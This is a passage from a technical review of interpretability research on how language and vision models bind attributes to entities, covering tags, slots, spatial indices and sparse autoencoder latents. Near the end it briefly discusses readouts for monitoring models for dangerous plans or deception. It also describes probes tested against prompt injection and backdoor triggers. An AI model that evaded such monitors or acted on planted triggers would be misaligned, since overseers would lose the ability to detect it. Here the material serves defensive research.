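Here $\mu_{\hat{c}}$ is the average activation for the task that the probe chose, $\mu_e$ is the average for the task that the model chose, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. If the probe and the model agree, the intervention changes nothing. In a version of the task with six pairs, the intervention raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. It also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right. A second implementation, which intervened at a fixed place, corrected at most 19% of the errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. Even pushing towards the known correct answer corrected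 at most 38% of the errors in those models, so a better probe would not have solved the problem.

The repair changes which attribute the model is about to name but not which one it has bound to the entity. Dai and colleagues read the pairing at the attribute's own token. Their prompts said, for example, that the CEO lives in Canada and that the person living in Canada is female. From the activation at "female", they could identify the right person in 95% of cases when the pairing fitted a stereotype and in 94% when it went against one. Such a monitor could check which pairing the model has recorded before anyone asks a question, and it only has to read one pairing from each vector.

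## Several bindings held in one vector

Tags let a language model bind a pair while leaving each word at its own token, so the model doesn't need one vector to hold the whole pair. Some vectors still hold a whole pair, and a few have to hold several pairs.

### A label stored with its option

Feng and Steinhardt found an exception to their tag mechanism in multiple-choice questions. Their prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then gave a film review to classify. Because the options came first, the model had to store what each letter meant before processing the review. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this format, so they used Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

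They wrote a second prompt with the letters exchanged ("A: Negative" and "C: Positive") and copied activations from the end of each of its lines into the first prompt. Copying only the activations at the last token of the option word, such as "ative" in "Negative", and at the whitespace after it reversed the model's answers almost completely, although the text at these tokens was the same in both prompts.

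If binding relied on tags alone, copying the vectors would have no effect here, because "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and its vector would contain the same word and the same tag in each. The experimenters did not change the vectors at the letters, which come earlier in the line. The copied vectors must therefore have contained information about the letter as well as the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

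The vector could be the sum of a direction for "Negative" and one for "C", rather than a separate direction for "Negative is C". This would resemble the lexical mechanism, in which the token "ale" holds "Ann". The task used five letters and two options, so the sum would need seven directions, while a conjunctive code, with one direction per pair, would need ten. With so few pairs, either code is feasible, and copying whole vectors cannot distinguish them.

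### The current character and the previous one

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey looked for vectors that describe two entities at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each introduced eight characters, with four sentences per character that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stops in layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to identify the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

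An ordinary linear probe has one direction per trait. It would do badly if the model used one direction for "this character is brave" and another for "the previous character is brave". Their multi-slot probe instead has $K$ sets of trait directions and learns which set to use for each character. Its prediction for character $e$ at token $t$ is

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t)$$

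where $h_t$ is the activation, $W_k$ contains the $k$-th set of trait directions, and $R_e$ determines how much weight each set gets for character $e$. The training does not specify what any set should be for.

The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one set, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. Of every 36 predictions, 8 concern the current character and 7 concern the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the others would therefore score about 27%, and one that also always got the previous character right would score about 46%. This fits the learned weights, where one set specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Further sets mainly added information about earlier characters, especially the first.

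So the vector at the end of a sentence about Bob also contains Alice's trait, in a different slot. The two sets of probe weights correlated at only 0.11. This resembles the code $Ax + By$ from the second section, but the second slot does not seem to be a rotated copy of the first. A rotation would preserve how similar the traits are to each other, but the two patterns of similarity correlated at just 0.34. An attention head that copies only part of a vector could distort the pattern this way. Probe weights are also an imperfect guide to the directions the model uses.

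Such slots would make a dictionary easy to misread. A latent for "the previous character is tall" would be active while the text describes Bob, so a researcher who labelled it from the surrounding words would probably think it represented something about Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that automatic labelling methods could mislabel latents in this way.

They then tested whether the model uses the second slot, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." For the question of who came after Alice, they made another list with Alice and Carol swapped, and copied its activations for Bob and David into the original list. The model became more likely to answer "David", who followed Alice in the other list, even though the activations for Alice had not changed.

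The model also uses the slot to compare neighbours. When Bogdan and Lindsey added the direction for "the previous person is uncool" at the token "cool", the model became more likely to report that two neighbours had opposite traits. The effect appeared when they added the direction to the input of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but not when they added it to the information that attention heads read from the token.

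But the model did not use the second slot to answer simpler questions, such as whether anyone was tall or who the tall person was. Changing the activations at Alice's tokens changed these answers, but changing them at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe could read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens.

### Two clauses that share an object

Some sentences put more pressure on a single vector. Bogdan and Lindsey used prompts like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". If the vectors at "food" and "drinks" simply added up the names and verbs in their sentences, they would contain

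$$\text{food} + \text{Alice} + \text{prepares} + \text{Bob} + \text{consumes}$$

$$\text{drinks} + \text{Bob} + \text{prepares} + \text{Alice} + \text{consumes}$$

The last four terms are the same, so a model that relied on these sums could not recover which attribute belongs to which entity, as with the red square and the blue circle.

They tested 100 such texts with four questions each. The smallest model, Qwen3-32B, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently. A score of up to 75% is not good evidence of success, because a model could reach it by storing one of the two clauses at each object and guessing the other.

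Two controls suggest that the shared object causes the difficulty. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". It still has one object and two people, but each name comes after the object and its verb, so the vector at "Alice" can store "food, prepared" and the vector at "Bob" can store "food, consumed".

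In principle, a model could use tags to solve the original version too, by giving each of the four clauses a different tag, with the first two tags at "food" and the last two at "drinks". But if the tags are values along a single direction, like the ordering index in Llama 2 7B, two tags at one token would merge into one value. This might be why many models fail, but Bogdan and Lindsey did not test it.

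They suggest three ways the newest models could succeed. The models might have a direction for each combination of name and verb, such as "Alice prepares". They might put each name in the same slot as its verb. Or they might store one clause at "food" and the other at the full stop that follows, so no vector has to hold both. Only the first would need explicit conjunctions. The two models are closed, so their behaviour is the only evidence, and it fits all three.

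The test also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing can first restate the facts as four separate sentences, which most models handle easily.

### A whole scene in one vector

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, much as a language model keeps one for each word. Many also have a summary token, and some applications, such as comparing an image with a caption, use only that token's vector. This single vector has to describe every object in the image.

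Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a way to measure how well a vector does this. Let $F$ record which features are present in a scene, such as "red" and "square", and let $O$ record which objects are present, such as "red square". The binding information in a representation $Z$ is the mutual information

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects in bits, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Z$. Some of this information is only about features, since a scene with no red in it can't contain a red square. The objects determine the features, so the information about pairing alone is

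$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

For two objects that differ in both colour and shape, the maximum is the single bit that a plain sum of features lacks.

The images in their main experiment were much more crowded. For each one, they chose six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random locations. In the test images, the uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 came from the features and 32.9 from how they were paired.

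They trained probes on DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, to predict whether each of the 64 possible objects was present. Each probe also received the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. The total prediction loss gave an estimate of $H(O \mid Z)$.

| Probe | Vectors available | Pairing information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
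| Quadratic | Summary token | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary token | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention, then quadratic | All spatial tokens | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The quadratic probe can multiply entries of the vector by each other, and the deep network has four layers. The attention probe first selects the patches most useful for the object in question. When the object was in the image, the probe's highest weight almost always fell on the patch that contained it. The patch vectors therefore keep nearly all of the pairing information, roughly one object at a time.

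The summary vector seems to lose more than half of the binding information, although a better probe might recover more. If the information is really gone, later layers that receive only this vector cannot restore it, because processing a vector never adds information about the original scene.

The 0.8% figure probably understates how much pairing information the linear probe recovers. To treat all the probes of the summary token alike, Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information that a quadratic probe could find, but a linear probe finds less of it. Subtracting only the feature information that the linear probe finds would give about 3.1 bits of pairing information, or 9%, which is still far less than the quadratic probe recovers.

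### What a linear encoder can read

Apart from the ReLU, an SAE latent has the same form as a linear probe. The linear result therefore suggests that no single latent could reliably indicate whether one of these crowded images contains a red square, even in a dictionary large enough for all 64 pairs.

If the summary vector had a clear, independent direction for every pair, a linear probe should be able to read the pairs. The vector has 1,024 entries, which is more than enough for 64 independent directions. Given the result, DINOv2 probably doesn't use a conjunctive code here, or else other information obscures it.

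Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe with a more restricted form. For each combination of colour $c$ and shape $s$, it calculates

$$(U_c\, x) \cdot (V_s\, x)$$

and adds a constant. All red objects share the matrix $U_{\text{red}}$, and all squares share $V_{\text{square}}$. The probe had a sixth as many parameters as the unrestricted one, and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a conjunctive encoding of objects based on their features.

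But a code with slots could produce the same result. Suppose $U_{\text{red}}\,x$ lists how much red there is in each region of the image, and $V_{\text{square}}\,x$ lists where the squares are. Their inner product is large only if something red and something square are in the same region. The vector would then contain "red at the top left" and "square at the top left", but "red square" would appear only when the probe multiplied the two lists.

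An SAE trained on such vectors could have some latents for a colour in a particular region and others for a shape in a particular region. It could also learn a latent for "red square at the top left", since a threshold can require both parts to be present. To find red squares anywhere, a researcher would have to combine latents for many regions. So the limit applies to single latents, and a dictionary could still spread the pairing information over several.

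### Two objects instead of eighteen

Linear methods do much better when there are fewer objects. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested DINOv2 and CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, on scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the image vectors of the scenes that contained it. The sum of the two objects' vectors explained 75% to 88% of the variance in the image vectors, depending on the model and the dataset.

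This figure alone is weak evidence of binding, because a plain sum of colour and shape vectors can also be written as a sum of one vector per object. Uselis and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's image vector and added the vector for a similar object, such as one with a different colour. Probes read the edited vectors correctly 94% to 98% of the time. So with two objects, the image vector seems to contain linearly readable information about which attributes belong together.

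Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, varied the number of objects. The accuracy of linear probes on CLIP's image vectors fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, while for captions it stayed above 0.8. They suggest that captions are easier because they keep objects in separate tokens, whereas an image encoder has to disentangle the objects first. Crowding therefore probably explains much of why linear probes nearly failed on Huang and colleagues' images but succeeded here with two objects, although the two groups measured different things.

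CLIP often fails to use this information when it compares an image with captions. It recognises the colours and shapes but has trouble matching each colour to its shape. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that an idealised version of CLIP must have this problem, because its vector for two objects would be the same regardless of which object had which attribute. The success of linear probes shows that CLIP's real vectors differ from this ideal.

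Uselis and colleagues have a different explanation. They find that CLIP combines colour and shape into an object vector in a complicated way that differs between combinations, so its image and text encoders are unlikely to agree on an unseen object. In small models they trained from scratch, binding did extend to new combinations if the training data covered enough others. The object vectors in these models depended on products of the attributes, so they contained interaction terms.

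A probe can thus find bindings in CLIP's vectors that CLIP's own comparison misses, as with the previous character in Qwen3-32B. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same limitation. Its results also vary with the images. The share of pairing information fell from 59% to 45% in a test with 3D scenes as more objects blocked each other from view, and it was between 40% and 47% on photographs. These results all concern vision models, and a language model rarely has to describe 18 objects at a single token.

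### Binding errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models pass the patch vectors to a language model, so they can represent each object at its own tokens. This should let them avoid most of the problems with summary vectors, but they still make mistakes in crowded scenes, such as reporting a blue circle when the image contains a blue square and a red circle.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined how the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents objects. They showed it single letters in four colours and four shapes, placed each combination at 81 locations and averaged the vectors at the patches that contained it. They compared the similarities between the 16 averages with two idealised patterns. In a compositional pattern, a green T is somewhat similar to a green L and to a red T. In a conjunctive pattern, every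 combination is equally different from all the others. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

A purely compositional code would also score 0.63 on the conjunctive pattern, so the second number isn't evidence of a partly conjunctive code. The two patterns resemble each other because both give each combination a similarity of 1 with itself. If sharing one attribute gives a similarity of one half in the compositional pattern and sharing none gives zero, the patterns have a correlation of 0.63. The gap between 0.93 and 1 could come from interaction terms, but it could also arise if colour affects the vectors more than shape does.

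This part of the study is about composition, since each image has only one object, and averaging over locations removes most of the position information in the vectors. The results still suggest why the model makes errors when there are many objects. To find a green T among green Ls and red Ts, an attention head compares its query with every patch, and every distractor matches half of the query. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared an attribute with the target.

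This interference can be strong. Suppose the target scores 2 and each of 49 distractors scores 1. After the softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, the target receives only 5%. If all the scores were five times as large, it would receive 75%. The head can therefore still find the target among compositional vectors, but it has to be much more selective. With a conjunctive code, the distractors would match less.

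### Spatial indices

Location can serve as a tag in images, since two objects are rarely in the same place. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses it this way. They gave the model an image and a caption that described all but one of the objects, and it had to describe the remaining one. In the final token's activations, that object's location appeared first, most clearly around layer 19, and its colour and shape appeared a few layers later. The model seems to determine the object's location and then use it to retrieve the other attributes.

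To test this, Assouel and colleagues used images with four objects and asked the model for the colour of one of the shapes. An attention head finds an image patch by comparing its query with a vector called the patch's key. As in Feng and Steinhardt's tag swap, they averaged the difference between the keys at two locations over many images, then used this average to swap the location information of two objects. In layers 21 to 28, the swap was 93% to 99% effective at making the model report the other object's colour.

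The location signal was weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, which is also when the model makes more binding errors. In these cases, Assouel and colleagues replaced the final token's vector in layer 18 with an average from images in which all the objects differed and the missing object was at the same location.

| Grid of objects | All objects differ | Objects share attributes | Shared attributes, vector replaced |
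|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that a weak location signal causes some of the errors. The replacement isn't a practical fix, because the experimenters had to know where the missing object was.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced where the location signal comes from. They showed models three objects in a row or column and asked questions such as what colour the object to the left of another was. A linear probe could read each object's place in the order from the vectors that the vision encoder passed to the language model. It could also read this from background patches, which formed strips aligned with the objects.

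Exchanging the whole strips reliably changed the answer, but exchanging only the patches that contained the left and right objects did not. This seems to conflict with the key swaps, which affected only the objects' own patches. But Assouel and colleagues asked about a named shape, whereas Cui and colleagues asked about an object's position relative to another, so the model may have used the background differently.

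When Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the vision encoder's output, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above chance. The language model then formed its own ordering signal in its middle layers, at the objects' patches. The model apparently has a backup mechanism that works more like the binding of words in a text.

Cui and colleagues also tried to strengthen the signal in photographs by adding the probe's directions to every patch vector. The task was to say whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% in Gemma 3 4B and from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B. The method corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. They chose the strength of the change separately for each image, which inflates these figures, but they report that the gains persist when they choose it on other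 images. Unlike the replacement in layer 18, this method does not require knowing where any object is.

### One object at a time

Another way to reduce interference is to look at objects one by one, as people do in Treisman's theory of attention. Some vision-language models learn to do something similar by "pointing", which means writing the coordinates of each object before they answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that while Molmo-7B wrote an object's coordinates, its attention was concentrated on that object, although training had set no target for attention. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. A small group of heads in layer 19 accounted for much of this effect.

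They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find a coloured letter among 50 objects. One answered directly, and the other first pointed to the objects by listing their coordinates, colours and shapes. Both were nearly perfect on images with a single target, like those in training. With several targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that pointed still did well. In a counting task, they trained both versions on images with at most ten objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The version that pointed generalised well, but the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero on the larger counts.

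Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that attending to objects in turn solves the binding problem for these models. The written list could also be part of the reason. An entry such as "shape T, colour gray" gives each object its own text tokens, so the model can read the pairs from the text when it answers instead of searching the image again. On photographs, the version that pointed also generalised better to larger counts, but both versions struggled even with numbers of objects they had seen in training.

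## What sparse autoencoders and other readouts recover about binding

Most of the experiments so far tested a guess about what a model stores, such as a tag or a location. Training an SAE requires no such guess, so its dictionary could reveal forms of binding that nobody has thought to look for. The dictionary could also contain conjunctions that the model doesn't use, as it did in the toy models of the first section.

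### Words in context

*Towards Monosemanticity* found separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry. Each latent is a conjunction, since it requires both a type of word and a topic, but these latents don't solve a binding problem. The vector at "of" describes one word in one text, so "preposition" and "scientific text" are enough to describe it, just as "red" and "triangle" are enough to describe a scene with a single object.

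Larger dictionaries tend to have more special cases of this kind. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite another example from the same study. A latent for base64 text (data written as a string of letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting alone doesn't show how the model represents a word and its context. If it adds a direction for each, the change in activations from a scientific to a poetic context should be about the same for verbs as for prepositions. We could then measure that change at verbs, add it at a preposition in a scientific text, and expect the latent for scientific prepositions to switch off and the one for poetic prepositions to switch on. If the model instead has an unrelated direction for each combination of word and context, adding the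 change measured at verbs should have little effect.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents in a large dictionary consist of simpler parts. They took an SAE for GPT-2 Small with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE on its decoder directions. This meta-SAE had only 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

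In a test of whether the parts made sense, the language model GPT-4o-mini read a description of a latent's parts and picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

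The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar latent from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many latents in a large dictionary are therefore close to sums of latents in a smaller one, as expected from the sparsity argument. But larger SAEs also capture new information, since adding some of their latents to a smaller SAE improved its reconstructions.

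This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain composites, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 works. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so most of what distinguishes the two may be in the 45% of the variance that the parts don't explain. This remainder could include interaction terms, but it also includes ordinary error from approximating 49,152 directions with 2,304.

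A meta-SAE also can't show whether a composite latent responds to the pairing of attributes, because it analyses the latent's direction and not the inputs that activate it. Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with a hypothetical "blue square" latent made of "blue" and "square". The meta-SAE would find the same parts whether or not the latent distinguished a blue square beside a red circle from a red square beside a blue circle.

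### Latents that change their meaning

A latent for a binding tag would be active for unrelated things in different texts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports some dense latents that behave a little like this. Dense latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and some researchers suspected they were artefacts of training.

To test that suspicion, they took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the residual stream.

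Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both directions along a line. We might expect a similar pair for an ordering index that varies along a single direction. Some dense latents track position, but as distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, not as place in a list.

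In some pairs in the middle layers, one latent stayed active over a long stretch of text, and the other became active when the topic changed. In one text, the first latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents.

They then had Gemma continue various texts while they steered its activations towards one latent or the other. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages in that text that had activated the first latent or to those that had activated the second. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the intended topic. Among the eleven most successful pairs, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear. When it compared the continuations with passages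 from other texts, it called 53% to 80% unclear.

We would expect this if the latents point to whatever the current topics are. But a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble a passage about healthcare, so the judge would also struggle if the latents had fixed, abstract meanings. For example, one latent could stand for background information and the other for current events, which would fit both texts above. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such meanings are hard to rule out and that their results don't prove a binding mechanism.

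"Binding" here also means linking a direction to a topic. To connect these latents to entities and attributes, an experiment would have to show that a pair of them distinguishes Alice from Bob, and that swapping the two latents' activations swaps the countries the model assigns to Alice and Bob.

### SAE latents on a binding task

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, applied SAE latents to a binding task, but used them to sort prompts, not to look for tags. Each prompt to Gemma 2 2B listed ten groups, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asked about one of them. The ordering index explained the answers well near the ends of the list and poorly in the middle, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found.

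For many pairs of prompts, Li and colleagues swapped the final-token vectors and checked whether both new answers matched what a purely positional account predicts. Only 24% of the pairs passed. The researchers then searched for a large set of prompts in which at least 98% of the pairs passed, and found one made up mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last group.

Next, they trained two classifiers to predict whether a new prompt belongs to this set. One received only the queried group's position in the list, and the other received SAE latents. Interchange intervention accuracy was 90% on the prompts the first classifier accepted and 98% on those the second accepted.

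The SAE latents therefore seem to contain information, beyond the place in the list, about when the positional account holds. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier can also raise its score by accepting fewer prompts. Nor does the comparison show that any single latent represents "third group" or a pair such as "John and beer", since the classifier can combine many latents. In a separate task about the languages of cities, Li and colleagues examined the highest-weighted latents and found only weak signals related to the languages.

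### Whether latents combine like parts

In a well-factored dictionary, adding a compatible property to a description should activate more latents and leave the existing ones active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by adding adjectives to nouns. If "This is a shovel" becomes "This is a yellow shovel", the latents for the shovel should stay active. The test used 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each and compared only the latents active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the original latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

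In toy data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs passed a similar test, so these losses are not inevitable. But an SAE that always keeps the same number of latents active cannot pass, because it has to drop an old latent whenever it adds a new one.

Composite latents are one possible cause, because a "yellow shovel" latent could replace the one for "shovel". But the pattern was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues designed partly to stop specific latents from replacing general ones, so composites are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's computation. At the noun, most of these had pre-activation values near zero, and few were strongly negative. This suggests that the information had faded from the vector or was never kept there, rather than being actively suppressed.

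Even a perfectly factored dictionary would lose some latents in this test. The word before "shovel" is "a" in "This is a shovel" and "yellow" in "This is a yellow shovel", so an echo feature for the previous word should change. The vector at a noun encodes more than the noun's meaning, so a change in its latents does not necessarily mean that the model represents the shovel differently.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the latents' effects on the model's output add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed different subsets of them and measured the model's response. If the effects are additive, the response when only the latents in subset $S$ remain should be

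$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the effect of keeping latent $i$. They measured how much of the variance in the response the best additive formula left unexplained. To give a sense of scale, if there were only two latents and the response occurred only when both were present, a third of the variance would be unexplained.

They tested three models on six behaviours, including copying, subject-verb agreement and recalling facts. In many of these 18 settings, the additive formula explained most of the variance. They fitted it to 256 subsets per prompt and used it to rank 128 others by their effect. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents raised this to 0.996.

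The result also depends on which directions the SAE uses. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into other directions in the same subspace without changing their total. The original latents were more additive than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was 2% with the original latents and 12% after rotation. This is evidence that the latents are useful units for describing the model's behaviour.

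Pair terms in this experiment don't imply that the vector contains a conjunction. The experimenters remove contributions by subtraction, so any departure from additivity must come from how later layers process the vector. Those layers could, for example, respond only when "red" and "square" are both present, even if the two directions are separate. The test also changes latents at only one token, so it would miss an interaction between matching tags at two different tokens.

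Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined several steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Adding pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. The effects of changing features one at a time are therefore not always a reliable guide to the effect of changing several at once.

### A separate component for combinations

If combinations matter, a dictionary could have a dedicated component for them. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks store both which features are present and how those features combine, and that ordinary SAEs capture only the first. His architecture, as the paper describes it, adds a second component that takes the latents' activations $f_i$ and corrects the SAE's reconstruction. One part of the correction is a weighted sum of the activations. The other starts from the products of all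 pairs:

$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j \,(v_i \odot v_j)$$

Each latent has a short learned vector $v_i$, and $\odot$ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. With 50,000 latents there are about 1.25 billion pairs, but the component only has to learn 50,000 vectors.

On activations from the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, training the SAE and the new component together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. Claflin also replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The new architecture reduced this distance by 52%.

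Most of the improvement came from the weighted sum, which by itself reduced the distance by 51%. The products alone reduced it by 9%, and adding them to the weighted sum gained only about one percentage point. An ordinary decoder also calculates a weighted sum of latents, so the improvement from this part isn't evidence of interactions between features. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE could learn some of the same information. The added component accounts for about a third of all the parameters, which gives the new architecture a further advantage over the SAE alone.

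The evidence for meaningful interactions comes from a smaller experiment on texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Claflin trained another SAE on the combination component and selected the feature, out of 7,500, that responded most strongly to differences between the four kinds of text. Changing this feature altered the model's preference for words like "profoundly" and "totally", and the effect depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). A feature that did not respond to the differences had no such effect.

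A single feature with this p-value is weak support for a general theory. The new features were also hard to interpret, and often activated most strongly on words such as "that" or on closing brackets. Formality and emotion describe a whole text, so the experiment had no separate entities to bind them to. With two objects at the same token, this component would have the same problem as PolySAE, because the products of the latents for red, blue, square and circle are the same whether the square is red and the circle blue or the square is blue and the circle red.

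### From concepts to propositions

Another approach is to build a readout specifically for relations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may be necessary. It studies the J-lens, a method Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to translate a model's activations into words before the model produces any output. The J-lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. It then lists the words whose directions are most active.

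Such a list could help monitor a model for dangerous plans. But it might not show who is deceiving whom, because the concepts are the same whether the model intends to deceive its user or the user intends to deceive the model.

Dawlah and colleagues wrote sentences in which an entity either performed or received an action, and varied the word order and grammar so that neither revealed the role. In all three models tested (12 to 27 billion parameters), a linear probe on the full activation identified the role almost perfectly. When the probe received only the part of the activation that the J-lens captures, it did worse than with a random subspace of the same size. The residual stream therefore encodes each entity's role, but mostly outside the part that the J-lens translates into words.

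The interventions gave less uniform results. In two of the models, pushing the activation along an estimated role direction changed which entity the model named as performing the action. But on a stricter measure of whether the binding itself changed, the push had no more effect than the controls. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions damaged binding specifically in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not in the other two models. Dawlah and colleagues can't tell whether this difference comes from the model's size or its training to follow instructions.

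An SAE doesn't have to use directions for words, so it could in principle learn latents for roles or tags. Someone would still have to work out which tags belong together. Propositional probes, which Feng and colleagues built on the binding subspace described earlier, do this explicitly. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they work as follows:

1. Probes for names and occupations read the activation at each token. They find "Greg" and "Laura", and "nurse" and "physicist".
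2. The method compares the parts of these activations that lie in the binding subspace. It calculates a similarity between each occupation and each name.
3. It assigns each occupation to the name with the highest similarity.

With made-up numbers, the similarities might be:

| | Greg | Laura |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| physicist | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The output would then be the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). If the text swapped the two occupations, the word probes would detect the same four words, but the similarities would change.

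The method needs probes for individual words but not for pairs. It also requires each activation to describe only one name or attribute, along with its tag.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on the same kind of information rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions that the output and the correct answer share by the number that appear in either. The probes scored within 10% of what asking the model directly achieved.

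They also tested the probes in three situations that make a model's answers unreliable. In a prompt injection, the text contains instructions meant to mislead the model. In a backdoor attack, someone has trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In cases of gender bias, the model may rely on occupational stereotypes instead of the text. In all three, the decoded propositions remained faithful to the text even though the model's answers did not. Dai and colleagues found something similar for stereotypes with their grid of entities and relations.

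These results suggest that a model can bind the attributes correctly and still give the wrong answer, as in the recall experiments of Ravulapalli and colleagues. But Feng and colleagues tested their method only on a fixed list of relations and possible values. The probes would miss any other kind of fact, and if the model had recorded the wrong pairing, they would presumably output that pairing.

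### Which parts of two tokens attention compares

The binding subspace is identified from changes in the model's answers, so it doesn't show which attention heads do the matching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* examines the heads directly. A head computes a query $q$ from the current token's activation and compares it with a key $k$ from an earlier token. Their scaled inner product determines how much attention the earlier token receives.

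This single number doesn't reveal why two tokens match. The method therefore collects many queries and keys that match in one respect, such as their place in a list, and compares them with queries and keys that don't:

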